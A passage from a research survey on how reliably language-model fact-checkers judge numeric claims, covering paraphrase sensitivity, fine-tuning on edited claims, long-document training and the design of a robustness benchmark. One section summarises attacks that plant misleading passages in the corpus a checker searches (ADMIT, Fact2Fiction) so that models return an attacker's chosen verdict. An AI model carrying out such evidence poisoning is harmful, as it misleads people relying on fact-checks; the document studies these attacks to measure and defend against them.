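1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) found this difference between the average and the worst case in question answering. Stronger models made fewer errors on a single paraphrase, but many answers that had been right still became wrong for at least one of five paraphrases. The test used factual questions without documents, so its error rates don't apply to checking claims against a report.

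When the checker has to search for its evidence, rewording the claim can also make it miss the right passage. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes a study that rewrote FEVER claims in informal language. One search system found 90% of the needed documents with the original claims but only 72% with the rewritten ones. A checker can therefore return a wrong verdict on the port's diesel use even if its language model interprets both wordings correctly. *DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on checkers that search for evidence, in which the attacker controls only the claim.

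### When someone can plant evidence

An attacker who can add text to what the checker reads doesn't need to disguise the claim. Adding text is easiest when the checker searches the open web or pages that anyone can edit. An outsider usually can't add to the port's official report, but the port authority could put a false diesel figure in it.

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how well planted passages work when genuine evidence is also present. They started with claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly, then added up to five misleading passages per claim to the collection that the checker searched. With five added passages and ten retrieved, at least half of what the checker read was genuine, but 11 language models still gave the attacker's chosen verdict 75% of the time on average. A single planted passage misled GPT-4o on 21% to 48% of the claims, depending on the dataset.

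These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may be better at weighing conflicting sources. But a planted passage does support the false claim, so a checker has to decide which source to trust as well as understand what each one says. When it can't decide, "not enough evidence" would be a safer verdict. The ADMIT study counted that answer as a failed attack, so the 75% includes only cases where the models gave the wrong verdict.

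The risk remains when a checker splits a claim into parts, because an attacker can plant evidence against each part. *Fact2Fiction* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this against checkers that use agents and succeeded more often than earlier attacks. It also used the checkers' explanations of their verdicts, so explanations that help readers judge a verdict can also help attackers.

Existing defences address few of the known attacks on fact-checkers. Liu and colleagues surveyed 53 attacks in 2025 and found that defences addressed ten of the 38 that target claims and two of the 13 that target evidence. They also found no common benchmark for comparing attacks and few tests of checkers built on large language models. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) still judged defences against manipulated evidence insufficient, including against attacks that need only one planted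 document.

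## Can training make a checker robust to edits?

Training on edited claims can teach even a small model to reject nearly all wrong numbers of the kinds it trained on. But it can also make the model worse at comparisons that the training left out, and nobody has shown that the model can still reject wrong numbers when checking claims against a 200-page document. Models that other researchers trained to judge claims about long texts improved greatly on claims like the ones they trained on, but much less on claims written by people.

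### Training on edited claims

In the October 2026 study that tested GPT-5.4 Pro, Aarnes and Setty also fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on QuanTemp's fact-checked claims. Half of the training examples were unedited, and the other half each had one of the six edits used in the test, such as a number written in words or hidden behind # signs. No test claim was an edited copy of a training claim.

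They trained the models with low-rank adapters, which leave the original model unchanged and add a small trainable part. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large matrices. An adapter replaces such a matrix *W* with

*W* + *BA*,

where *B* has only 32 columns and *A* has only 32 rows. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together hold about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. Training only *B* and *A* is cheap, so Aarnes and Setty could compare about 20 versions.

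The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the 8-billion-parameter model. Harmless edits are those that keep the number right.

| Training | Unedited true claims | True claims, harmless edits | Label-flipping edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 84.9 | 62.8 |
| Unedited claims only | 95.8 | 95.8 | 8.7 |
| Unedited and edited claims | 93.2 | 91.4 | 97.7 |
| Edited claims only | 94.7 | 94.5 | 98.7 |

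The untrained model's score of 62.8% excludes replies with no usable verdict. The model gave no usable verdict for about 18% of the label-flipping edits, averaged over the six types. Counting those as errors would lower its score to between 50% and 60%. The trained models almost always gave a usable verdict.

Aarnes and Setty compare these scores with 74.0% for GPT-5.4 Pro, but most of that gap comes from masked numbers and minus signs. On the other four edits, the published figures imply that the model trained on both kinds of claim rejected 97% of the wrong numbers, compared with 90% for GPT-5.4 Pro and about 81% for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model. The small trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 Pro is therefore seven points on these four edits, compared with 24 overall.

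Model size made some difference. After the same training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 97.6% on label-flipping edits, and the two smaller models scored 88%. A lighter method, which trains only 20 vectors placed in front of the prompt, scored 35.8%.

Aarnes and Setty also conclude that training on unedited examples, rather than edited ones, makes a model reject more true claims. The model trained only on edited claims accepted 250 of the 264 unedited true claims, and the model trained on both kinds accepted 246. This evidence is thin because each model was trained only once, and the four-claim difference could easily disappear in a second run.

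### Why ordinary training made things worse

The model trained only on unedited claims accepted 96% of true claims and 91% of claims that an edit had made false, so the numbers in a claim had almost no effect on its verdicts.

Aarnes and Setty argue that the model learned to confirm a claim's wording instead of checking it because it never saw a plausible claim whose number disagreed with the evidence. QuanTemp's evidence makes this easy, because the tone and argument of a fact-checker's article can reveal the verdict even without the summary. Changing a number in the claim doesn't change the article, so a model that had learned to recognise whether the fact-checker approved of the claim would keep answering "true", as this one did.

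The lack of written reasoning may also have contributed. The untrained model can write several hundred tokens of reasoning before its verdict, while the fine-tuned models give only the verdict. Reasoning helped the larger Qwen3-32B catch wrong numbers in the 2025 test. But the models trained on edited claims also give only a verdict, and they caught almost everything, so this can't be the main cause.

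### Leaving out one kind of edit

To see whether the training carries over to unfamiliar edits, Aarnes and Setty trained models on five of the six types of edit and tested them on the sixth. The training hardly helped with masking. A model that had never seen # signs in training rejected 13% of the masked claims, compared with 100% for the model trained on all six types and 9% for the untrained one. It helped more with minus signs, where the model rejected 67% of the claims against 27% without training, although only 52 claims had this edit. A model trained without numbers in words caught 62% of the wrong ones, fewer than the 70% caught by the untrained model.

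Training seems to work against the other three types of edit. The models rejected at least 94% of wrong approximations, wrong ranges and random replacements, even when the training left them out. Aarnes and Setty conclude that the gains extend to unseen kinds of edit.

This conclusion looks weaker when right numbers are counted too. Three of the edits have both a right and a wrong version. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of wrong numbers rejected, then the percentage of right numbers accepted, with their average in brackets.

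| Edit | No training | Trained on all six edits | Trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in words | 70, 87 (79) | 96, 91 (94) | 62, 93 (78) |
| Approximation | 85, 81 (83) | 96, 89 (92) | 98, 54 (76) |
| Range | 82, 85 (84) | 96, 93 (94) | 95, 66 (81) |

The model that never trained on approximations rejected 98% of the wrong ones, but it also rejected 46% of the right ones. For all three edits, a model trained on the other five was slightly worse than the untrained model at telling right from wrong. This comparison favors the untrained model because it leaves out replies with no verdict. Counting those replies as errors would put the trained models ahead, but mainly because they always give a verdict.

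Training on a single type of edit produced more extreme results. A model trained only on random replacements rejected 82% of correct ranges, presumably because it had learned to reject any claim whose number didn't exactly match the evidence. Such a model would reject "between 20 and 30 percent" when the figure in the evidence is 25 percent.

Liu and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained their encoder to mark unsupported words. Training data in which almost every answer contained an error made the encoder mark too many words as unsupported. Similarly, every random replacement in Aarnes and Setty's training set made a claim false, so the model had no examples of true claims with a changed number.

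### When the evidence changes instead

All of these edits change the claim. To test changes to the evidence instead, Aarnes and Setty used VitaminC, a dataset that Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) introduced in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. The dataset pairs each claim with two versions of one Wikipedia sentence, from before and after a revision.

To build the dataset, annotators looked at about 305,000 revised sentences and found that 35% of the revisions changed a fact. Where possible, they then wrote one claim that only the old sentence supports and one that only the new sentence supports. In one example, an editor updated the sales figure for Toyota's Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The claim that more than 5 million were sold is false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one. The dataset also includes artificial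 revisions of evidence from FEVER.

In 2021, Schuster and colleagues found much the same weakness in ordinary training. They trained ALBERT, a small encoder, on FEVER and then showed it evidence rewritten to reverse the verdict. The model changed its answer only 56% of the time. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86% and lowered accuracy on FEVER by less than one point.

Aarnes and Setty kept only the real revisions that changed a number, leaving 5,227 pairs. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's results on these pairs and on the QuanTemp test, which includes both edited and unedited claims. They did not report a comparable QuanTemp score for the untrained model.

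| Training | VitaminC: single items | VitaminC: pairs | QuanTemp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 84.3% | not reported |
| QuanTemp, edited claims | 78.4% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| VitaminC, revised evidence | 98.1% | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| Both | 98.3% | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Training on edited claims lowered the model's pair accuracy by 30 points. It accepted a claim that the evidence refuted in 31.5% of the pairs and rejected a claim that the evidence supported in 15.0%. These rates add up to only slightly more than its 45.5% failure rate, so when it failed a pair, it almost always gave both versions of the claim the same verdict.

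The gain from training on VitaminC is smaller than it looks. Aarnes and Setty counted replies without a usable verdict as errors, and the untrained model gave 704 of them. When it did give a verdict, it was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 98.1% for the model trained on VitaminC. Most of the apparent improvement may come from learning to answer in the required form. The model trained on edited claims always gave a verdict, so unusable replies don't explain the harm from that training.

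### Why "$24.9 million" counted as more than $25 million

In one error, the model trained on edited claims answered that the evidence supported a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million, although the evidence gave $24.9 million.

Let *x* be the figure in the evidence and *c* the figure in the claim. The claim is true only if *x* > *c*. But the model seems to have checked whether the two figures were close, which amounts to asking whether

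|*x* − *c*| / *c*

is small. With *x* = 24.9 and *c* = 25, this is 0.4%, so the model accepted the claim. If a revision raised the figure to $25.3 million, the difference would be 1.2% and the model would accept the claim again, this time correctly, but it would fail the pair. A closeness rule also fails in the opposite direction. A film that grossed $40 million did gross more than $25 million, but the figures differ by 60%, so the rule would reject the claim.

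Checking how close a claim's number was to the one in the evidence worked well on the edited claims because most of the wrong numbers were far from the right ones. This method fails on many VitaminC claims, because Schuster and colleagues told annotators to avoid copying exact figures and suggested phrasing such as "more than *z*". Automatic editing can even train a checker on wrong labels for such claims. If the evidence gives 2.5 million, changing "more than 2 million" to "more than 1 million" leaves the claim true, but a program that labels every changed number as false would mislabel it.

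Better instructions only partly fixed the problem. Aarnes and Setty wrote a prompt explaining that a claim of "more than" holds only if the evidence exceeds the stated figure, however close the two are. This raised pair accuracy from 54.5% to 69.2%, still below the untrained model's. A prompt asking for a step-by-step comparison lowered it to 46.2%. The model left out the comparison and returned only a verdict of about 15 characters, so training on verdicts alone had apparently made it worse at following instructions.

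Aarnes and Setty conclude that robustness to edited claims and robustness to edited evidence are separate skills, and that a model can learn both together but can't gain one by learning the other. Their results justify testing both. But which side was edited can't fully explain the results, because a checker sees one claim and one text and can't know which was changed.

QuanTemp's evidence is also longer, typically about a page, while VitaminC's is a single sentence, with a median length of 26 words. A fact-checking article probably repeats the claim it discusses, so a model can detect that an edited claim no longer matches the one in the article. It can't do this with a single Wikipedia sentence. VitaminC also has many claims about upper and lower limits. Any of these differences could explain why the training didn't carry over.

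### Comparing numbers or recognising edits?

A model that scores 97.7% on edited claims may have learned either to compare numbers or to recognise edited claims. For masking and minus signs, recognising the edit is enough to label the claim correctly. Every training claim with # signs was false, so the model could score 100% on such claims without using the evidence.

Aarnes and Setty's main argument that the model compares claims with the source is that training helped most when the edited number was close to the original. They sorted the edited claims by how far apart the two numbers were. They argue that if the model were only spotting odd-looking edits, it should have improved equally at every distance or most on the numbers furthest from the original. The first three columns of figures come from their results, and the last shows the share of the untrained model's errors that training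 removed.

| Change in the number | Untrained | Trained | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 88.0% | 95.5% | 7.5 | 62% |
| 10–25% | 90.1% | 98.6% | 8.4 | 85% |
| 25–50% | 94.1% | 99.4% | 5.3 | 90% |
| 50–100% | 94.1% | 98.8% | 4.8 | 80% |
| Over 100% | 96.7% | 99.6% | 2.9 | 88% |

The argument is weaker than it seems, because the untrained model had the most room to improve on numbers that were changed only slightly. When an edit more than doubled a number, the untrained model was already right 96.7% of the time, so training could have added at most 3.3 points. Training removed the smallest share of errors on the most slightly changed numbers.

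The ranges are better evidence that the model compares numbers. "Between 20 and 30 percent" and "between 30 and 40 percent" look like the same kind of edit, but only the first fits evidence of 25 percent. The model trained on all six edits accepted 93% of the correct ranges and rejected 96% of the wrong ones, so it can't have been relying on the format alone. The wrong ranges might still differ in some subtle way that the model can detect without the evidence. Running the model on the claims alone would test this, but Aarnes and Setty don't report doing so.

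The model probably does compare numbers, but only narrowly. It learned to check whether two figures match and how much leeway to allow for each format it saw in training, but not to work out what "more than" requires. Without examples, it often got "about" and "between" wrong too.

The improvement carried over to Spanish fact-checks, where accuracy on label-flipping edits rose from 73.7% to 97.1%, although the untrained model gave a usable verdict for only 175 of the 717 claims. The proportion of harmless edits the model accepted stayed at about 79%. On English claims from AVeriTeC, the trained and untrained models scored within the margin of error of each other, but the untrained model gave no usable verdict 37.5% of the time.

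These results all come from one family of models, and Aarnes and Setty again supplied the evidence for every claim. For the port's diesel claim, the results suggest testing a trained checker on "more than 12 percent" as well as "21 percent", since "more than 12 percent" is false if the cut was exactly 12 percent.

### Training on whole books

Researchers need thousands of claims with known verdicts to train a checker on long documents, and people would have to read the documents to write those claims. Pham and colleagues had language models write the claims instead. Their method, CLIPPER, uses 479 public-domain novels, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The novels average about 90,000 tokens.

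Giving a model a whole book and asking it to write claims worked badly. Only 27% of the 52 claims that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote this way had no faults. Some of the supposedly false claims were true, and many explanations cited the wrong chapters. This is expected because a model that can't reliably check claims about a novel will also struggle to write them.

CLIPPER therefore compresses the book first. One model writes an outline of each chapter, which reduces the book to about a tenth of its length, and another writes a summary of about 600 tokens. Claude then writes pairs of true and false claims from the outlines and explains which chapters prove or disprove them. Of 66 claims written this way, 83% had no faults. Each claim cost about 5 cents, compared with $1.70 for one that a person wrote for NoCha.

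Pham and colleagues trained three small models on 16,000 of these claims, with the explanations and the full text of the books. The table shows pair accuracy, for which guessing would score 25%. ProLong is a version of Llama adapted to long texts.

| Model | CLIPPER's own test | NoCha |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.0% → 73.9% | 24.1% → 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 76.0% | 16.5% → 32.2% |
| ProLong 8B | 34.5% → 75.0% | 16.9% → 32.3% |

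The models improved greatly on new books with the same kind of claims, but on NoCha's human-written claims they went from worse than guessing to slightly better. Pham and colleagues suggest that CLIPPER's claims cover events important enough to appear in a chapter outline, while human readers also ask about small details that an outline omits. The same would probably happen with annual reports. Claims written from a summary of the port's report might cover total diesel use but not the footnote on tugboats.

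Much of the improvement depended little on text length. Pham and colleagues also trained ProLong on claims about short stories averaging 742 tokens, or less than two pages. It then scored 63.0% on CLIPPER's test. Training on these stories produced about 70% of the gain on that test and a little under half of the gain on NoCha. Short texts are probably enough for a model to learn how to handle pairs of similar claims, and long texts then add something more.

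Training on dispersed evidence didn't help as expected either. One version of ProLong was trained only on claims that a single chapter could settle, and another only on claims that needed several chapters. The first version scored slightly higher even on claims that needed several chapters (78.2% against 74.8%). Pham and colleagues suspect that such claims are too hard for models of this size to learn from.

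The trained models still did worse on false claims than on true ones. In an analysis of claims that needed several chapters to check, the trained Qwen model wrongly rejected 37 true claims but accepted 97 false ones. Most of the false claims it accepted had a changed event or person. Training also lowered Llama's score on an instruction-following test from 59 to 45 out of 100, another sign that training for one kind of verdict can weaken other abilities.

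### Training on reports, papers and meetings

In *SynClaimEval*, Elaraby and Maheswari (2025) applied the same idea to nonfiction and varied the length of the training texts. They took 600 medical papers, government reports, meeting transcripts and stories, and cut each to at most 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 tokens. GPT-4o summarised the shortened text and wrote claims from the summary. Some unsupported claims added an invented detail, and others contradicted the source, for example by negating a statement or changing a name.

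They also had GPT-4o write harder claims that linked several facts or combined a statement with an argument against it. They then trained two small models, using about 4,000 claims at a time, and tested them on claims from new documents of the same kinds, on summary sentences from UniSummEval, and on FinDVer, whose long company filings were unlike anything in the training data. The scores are F1, out of 1.

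| Model | New documents, same kinds | UniSummEval | FinDVer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Llama, one kind of claim | 0.77–0.82 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Llama, mixed claims | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Llama, mixed claims and short human-written examples | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen, one kind of claim | 0.79–0.82 | 0.69–0.70 | 0.60–0.62 |
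| GPT-4o, untrained | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Training helped Llama, the weaker model, but mostly hurt Qwen, the stronger one. Qwen got worse on FinDVer and even on new documents of the kinds it had trained on. Llama's best result on FinDVer only matched that of the untrained Qwen.

Elaraby and Maheswari report that longer training texts consistently gave better results. But the longest were less than half as long as an average filing, and training on longer texts still hurt Qwen's results, though less than training on shorter ones. Training Llama on nearly 17,000 short human-written examples, with no long documents, raised its FinDVer score to 0.61. Training it on the mixed long-document claims raised the score to 0.63. That difference is about 14 claims out of 700 if accuracy rose as much as F1, and it could easily be chance.

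Training on more varied errors helped slightly. Using contradictions as well as invented details raised Llama's average score on FinDVer from 0.52 to 0.56 and Qwen's from 0.57 to 0.59. This agrees with Aarnes and Setty's finding that a model learns mainly the kinds of error it sees. *LongNovel* is also consistent with this, since planted errors accounted for most of its training gain.

### Newer methods for long documents

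Work from 2026 on training models to use long documents is mostly about answering questions rather than judging claims. *LongZero* (2026) creates artificial collections of documents that spread out the facts needed for an answer and include similar but wrong facts. A model trained on them has to combine distant evidence and reject near matches, as does a model checking claims against an annual report.

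*LongTraceRL* (2026) addresses a different weakness. Rewarding a model only for its final answer doesn't teach it how to reason over a long text. The problem should be worse for verdicts, since a guess between two options is often right. Several other 2026 methods therefore also reward a model for finding the right passages.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) uses the method closest to the edits in this section. It changes the names and numbers in 3,515 public documents, including company filings and court opinions, so a model that remembers the original will give wrong answers unless it reads the new version. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing it, but scored almost zero once the standard had been rewritten.

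The AllSpark Team had a large model answer questions about these documents with and without the text. They kept a question only if the model met at least 60% of the marking criteria with the text and at most 30% without it, and if the gap between the two scores was at least 40 points. Training on about 9,600 such examples raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, from 62.6% to 68.0% on Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning over long documents. Further training with rewards raised it to 69.8%.

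These edits change the evidence in long documents, which neither Aarnes and Setty nor Pham and colleagues did. But each question is paired with only one version of its document, so the model never has to give opposite verdicts on the same claim when a single number on page 161 changes.

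## What would a robustness test and a research agenda include?

A good test would have a checker judge the same claim against a short and a long version of one document, then repeat the comparison with a changed claim or document. Researchers have tried each part of this design, but nobody seems to have combined them in real documents of 100,000 tokens or more. We therefore don't yet know whether a model that catches a wrong number in a one-page document would also catch it in a 200-page report.

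### The closest existing studies

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. The researchers had GPT-4o plant errors in Chinese financial documents published after February 2025. In one example, the text gives passenger growth as 10.9% but a table shows 5.7%. Three experts reviewed each error. The hardest part of the benchmark has 24 documents of 32,000 to 120,000 words, with 83 planted errors in total.

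However, the models had to find the errors themselves instead of judging a given claim, and the documents had no matched short versions. The best F1 score was 60 out of 100 on industry research reports, which are short, and 10 on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest. These documents differ in more than length, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of length alone. The hard set is also small, with 83 errors. If a model found half of them, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

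Other studies have different gaps. *LongNovel* tests only 50 flawed summaries of texts of about 100,000 tokens, and only some of the summaries have planted errors. Dilmegani changed the figures in claims and tested the claims against up to a million tokens, but without a short version for comparison. For *LC-Eval*, GPT-4o summarised whole books in 4,000-token pieces and then wrote paragraphs of up to five true or false claims, but these claims don't come in matched pairs.

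### One revenue claim in eight versions

Suppose the port authority has two terminals. Page 58 of its report gives the North terminal's container fees for 2024 as 30.2 million euros, and page 143 gives the South terminal's as 18.4 million. The claim to check is that the authority earned 48.6 million euros from container fees that year.

| Figure in the claim | Document | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
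| 48.6 million | Original | Supported |
| 46.8 million | Original | Refuted |
| 48.6 million | South terminal changed to 16.6 million | Refuted |
| 46.8 million | South terminal changed to 16.6 million | Supported |
| about 49 million | Original | Supported |
| more than 49 million | Original | Refuted |
| 48.6 million | South terminal's figure removed | Not enough evidence |
| 48.6 million | Note on page 190 corrects South terminal to 16.6 million | Refuted |

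The first four versions pair each of two claims with each of two documents. Each claim is true of one document and false of the other, so a checker that ignores the document can't score above 50% on these four. They also include edits that make a false claim true, which Aarnes and Setty left out of their first test.

Changing the document takes more care than changing the claim. An editor who lowers the South terminal's fees to 16.6 million also has to change every total, percentage and chart that depends on them. Otherwise the document contradicts itself and the claim has no clear correct verdict. Removing the figure is harder still, because a reader could work it out from a total elsewhere. Even if the figure can't be recovered, some claims can still be checked. For example, a claim that total fees were 29 million would be false, because the North terminal alone earned more than that.

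A test can also present the evidence in three layouts: one sentence that gives the total, two figures side by side, or two figures 85 pages apart. Comparing accuracy on the first two layouts shows the effect of having to add the figures, and comparing the last two shows the effect of distance. Most tests of dispersed evidence can't separate the effect of distance from that of reasoning.

### Making the document longer

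The simplest way to make matched versions of different lengths is to cut down the full report. The versions could have 2,000, 16,000, 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Every version keeps the two fee figures and anything that qualifies them, such as the correction. The extra text in the longer versions then comes from the same report and contains realistic distractors, such as the 2023 fees, the 2024 budget and the income from rail freight.

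This makes the test realistic, but longer versions also have more near misses, so the effects of the two can't be separated. A subset of claims therefore needs two more versions, a short one with the near misses packed around the evidence and a long one without them. For the same subset, an editor would also move the evidence to the beginning, middle and end. Results from He and colleagues suggest that position still matters in financial documents. Seven of the nine models did worst on errors in the middle third. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 22.7 on errors in the first third, 13.1 in the middle third and 20.6 in the last.

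Every short version must contain the complete evidence. Cutting a document into pieces and checking each one is not an adequate control. In one comparison by He and colleagues, Qwen3-14B found 54% of the errors when it read pieces and 40% when it read the whole document, but the share of its reports that were right fell from 46% with the whole document to 19% with pieces.

Testing every combination would be wasteful. Four lengths, three positions, three layouts, two levels of distraction and eight versions make 576 prompts per claim, and some combinations make no sense, since two figures can't be 85 pages apart in a 2,000-token text. It would be better to run all eight versions at the shortest length and the full length, and to assign the other conditions to random subsets. With 340 claims, the runs at those two lengths would take 5,440 prompts and about 280 million tokens per model, far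 less than Roig's study used.

### Checking the labels and the evidence

People need to check every edited label, but only once, against the full report. A verdict that holds there also holds for any shorter version of the report that keeps the evidence and its qualifications. For 340 claims with eight versions each, this means 2,720 checks.

*XL-DocBench* (2026) shows that this is possible for very long documents. It has 1,519 questions about professional documents averaging 297 pages and 227,000 tokens. Language models proposed 3,550 questions, and 194 experts then read the documents, answered the questions again and marked the supporting pages and quotations. Only 59% of the proposals passed this check. The models had also proposed an average of 9.1 pages of evidence per question, while the experts needed only 2.3.

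The benchmark also has a useful test for dispersed evidence. Suppose a question *q* is meant to need every section in a set *U*. The question qualifies only if

for every *u* in *U*, nobody can answer *q* from the sections in *U* other than *u*.

For the revenue claim, this means hiding page 58, then page 143, and checking that the verdict becomes "not enough evidence" both times. In *XL-DocBench*, a language model applied the rule to whole chapters or sections, so this step was only a first filter before the experts' work.

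A correct verdict should earn full credit only if the checker also cites the right passage. In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models for the relevant pages, the regions on those pages, the facts they contain and the answer. Human annotators had marked all four for 1,124 questions about documents averaging 51 pages. Among GPT-5.4's correct answers, 29% came with a complete chain of evidence, 52% with a partly reliable one and 19% with a completely unreliable one. No other model had a higher share of complete chains.

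That standard is stricter than most fact-checking needs, because a model could fail it by drawing a box in the wrong part of the right page. For claims, a page number and a quotation should be enough. Reports repeat facts, so annotators would have to list every set of passages that settles a claim. Otherwise, a checker could lose credit for citing page 12 instead of page 58. A verdict of "not enough evidence" has no passage to cite, so it should earn full credit only if the checker also correctly judges the matching version that includes the evidence.

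Feng and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped when the evidence pages were further apart or fell into more separate clusters, which supports including layout in the test. But their questions with widely spread evidence may also be harder for other reasons. Testing the revenue claim in all three layouts would rule those reasons out.

### Keeping memory out

A test can appear to measure reading when the models already know the answers. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on claims under three conditions with the same prompt. The table gives the number of correct verdicts, calculated from the published percentages.

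| What the model saw | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 51 | 38 |
| Claim and search results | 24 | 33 |
| Claim and gold evidence | 55 | 39 |

With perfect evidence, the model got four more claims right on one dataset and one more on the other. A checker that ignored the evidence would score almost as well, so any test of document length built on these claims would show little loss of accuracy.

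Usmanova and colleagues blame poor search for the fall to 24. They are probably right, but the scoring may exaggerate its effect. If the search missed the evidence, "not enough evidence" was the correct verdict on the text in the prompt, but the test compared it with a label based on the full evidence. Labels in a robustness test must therefore be based on the text the checker receives.

Recent documents help until models have seen them. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps adding new claims and monitors whether models have already seen the test data. It also divides the evidence by date, so a claim that can't be verified at first may be settled later. Similarly, nobody could check the port's revenue claim before the annual report came out.

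Altered documents stay useful as tests for longer, because a model can't have memorized the new figures. *Learning to Learn from Context* argues for altering real documents because wholly invented ones tend to be simpler and more alike. Its results also suggest reporting scores separately for each kind of document. On an outside benchmark, training raised the score from 17.5% to 32.9% for fictional or unclassified material, but only from 9.0% to 14.1% for public documents.

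### What to report

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Loss from length | Accuracy on the short versions minus accuracy on the long versions of the same items |
| Pair accuracy | Share of minimal pairs with both verdicts right |
| False support | Share of refuted and undecidable items that the checker labels "supported" |
| False refutation | Share of supported and undecidable items that the checker labels "refuted" |
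| Worst case | Share of claims that the checker judges correctly in every condition |
| Unusable answers | Share of replies without a readable verdict, which also count as wrong |

Overall accuracy can hide the errors that matter most. In *OpenFC* (2026), a study of fact-checking with open web search, GPT-5.4 with search tools got 65.2% of verdicts right on a dataset with supported, refuted and conflicting claims. But only about half of the claims it labelled "supported" were actually supported, and it recognised just 9% of the conflicting ones.

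A high score on undecidable items can be just as misleading. When GPT-5.2 read page images in *XL-DocBench*, it was right on 88% of the unanswerable questions but only 23% of all questions, so it probably declined to answer far too often. An agent called MDocAgent, using GPT-5.4, answered too often instead. It was right on only 22% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 71% when GPT-5.4 read the full text itself. Partly relevant search results seem to have led the agent to answer.

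A robustness test should report both average accuracy and worst-case accuracy, the share of claims judged correctly in every condition, because the two can differ widely. A checker that averages 90% accuracy across ten conditions has a worst-case accuracy of 90% if it always fails on the same tenth of the claims, but zero if it fails on each claim in exactly one condition.

Some of these failures will be random, so part of the test has to run the same prompts twice. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* did this with an agent on two machines, using settings meant to make the output repeatable. Sixteen verdicts on AVeriTeC claims still changed, accuracy moved from 61% to 65%, and one of the effects under study shrank from 10 points to 6. A four-point difference between two conditions in a test of that size is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

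### How many claims?

Matched items make the test much smaller. Let *b* be the share of items that a checker gets right in the short version and wrong in the long one, and *c* the share that go the other way. The net loss is *b* − *c*. The number of items needed is about

*n* = [1.96√(*b* + *c*) + 0.84√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)]² / (*b* − *c*)².

The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real loss (power) and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none. If lengthening the document changes 8% of items from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the net loss is five points and *n* is about 340. If the test used different claims at each length, and accuracies were 85% and 80%, it would need about 900 claims per length, or 1,800 in total.

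Smaller effects need many more items. If 5% of answers change from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the net loss is two points and the test needs about 1,570 items. The most interesting question, whether length reduces accuracy more for one kind of edit than for another, also needs a larger sample. Detecting a five-point difference between two such losses would take about 675 items of each kind, assuming that both losses vary as much as in the first example and that the errors are independent.

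A model tends to get claims about the same document right or wrong together, so the test also needs more claims. With *m* claims per document and a correlation of *ρ* between their results, the sample must be larger by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For ten claims per document and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so the test would need about 500 claims from 50 documents instead of 340 claims. The confidence intervals should also account for the grouping of claims by document, because treating claims as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

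### How well could people do?

Even specialists can be poor judges of complicated claims. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level researchers to check claims from AI-written reports in their own fields, and hid among them some claims with known verdicts. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly, even though they knew they were being tested this way and that their full pay depended on passing.

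The specialists' score isn't an upper limit for checking a claim against one document, because they had to search the scientific literature, which can take hours per claim. The hidden set also had about four false claims for every true one, so always answering "unsupported" would have scored about 80%. The specialists must have accepted at least a quarter of the false claims, and their score could have been quite different on a set with equal numbers of true and false claims.

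People usually do better than language models on tasks with a given document, as they did with novels and company filings. But people also struggle to find errors without being told where to look. In He and colleagues' test, two finance students scored an F1 of 64, compared with 48 for GPT-4o. About 84% of the errors the students reported were real, but they missed roughly half of the errors in the documents.

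Huang and colleagues then let the specialists review a model's verdicts and reasons, and change the label when the model had the stronger evidence. After three rounds, with a better model each time, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The reviews took 35% of the specialists' time, and the original labelling took the rest. The project needed over 400 hours for 944 claims.

In the first round, the specialist usually accepted the correction when the model had been right and the specialist wrong, but the review corrected none of the 11% of hidden claims that both had got wrong. A benchmark that relies on such reviews can therefore keep the errors that people and models share. Some controlled edits can serve as hidden checks on the annotators, because the editor knows what changed.

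### Would the results carry over to other documents?

A system's performance on one dataset is a poor guide to its performance on another. Usmanova and colleagues ran the same systems on four datasets: general claims from the web (AVeriTeC), biomedical claims (SciFact), and climate claims from social media (ClimateCheck) and from other public sources (ClimateFEVER). The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for some of these systems. AIC CTU, by Ullrich and Drchal, won the FEVER 8 competition, and SANCTUARY was the runner-up.

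| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
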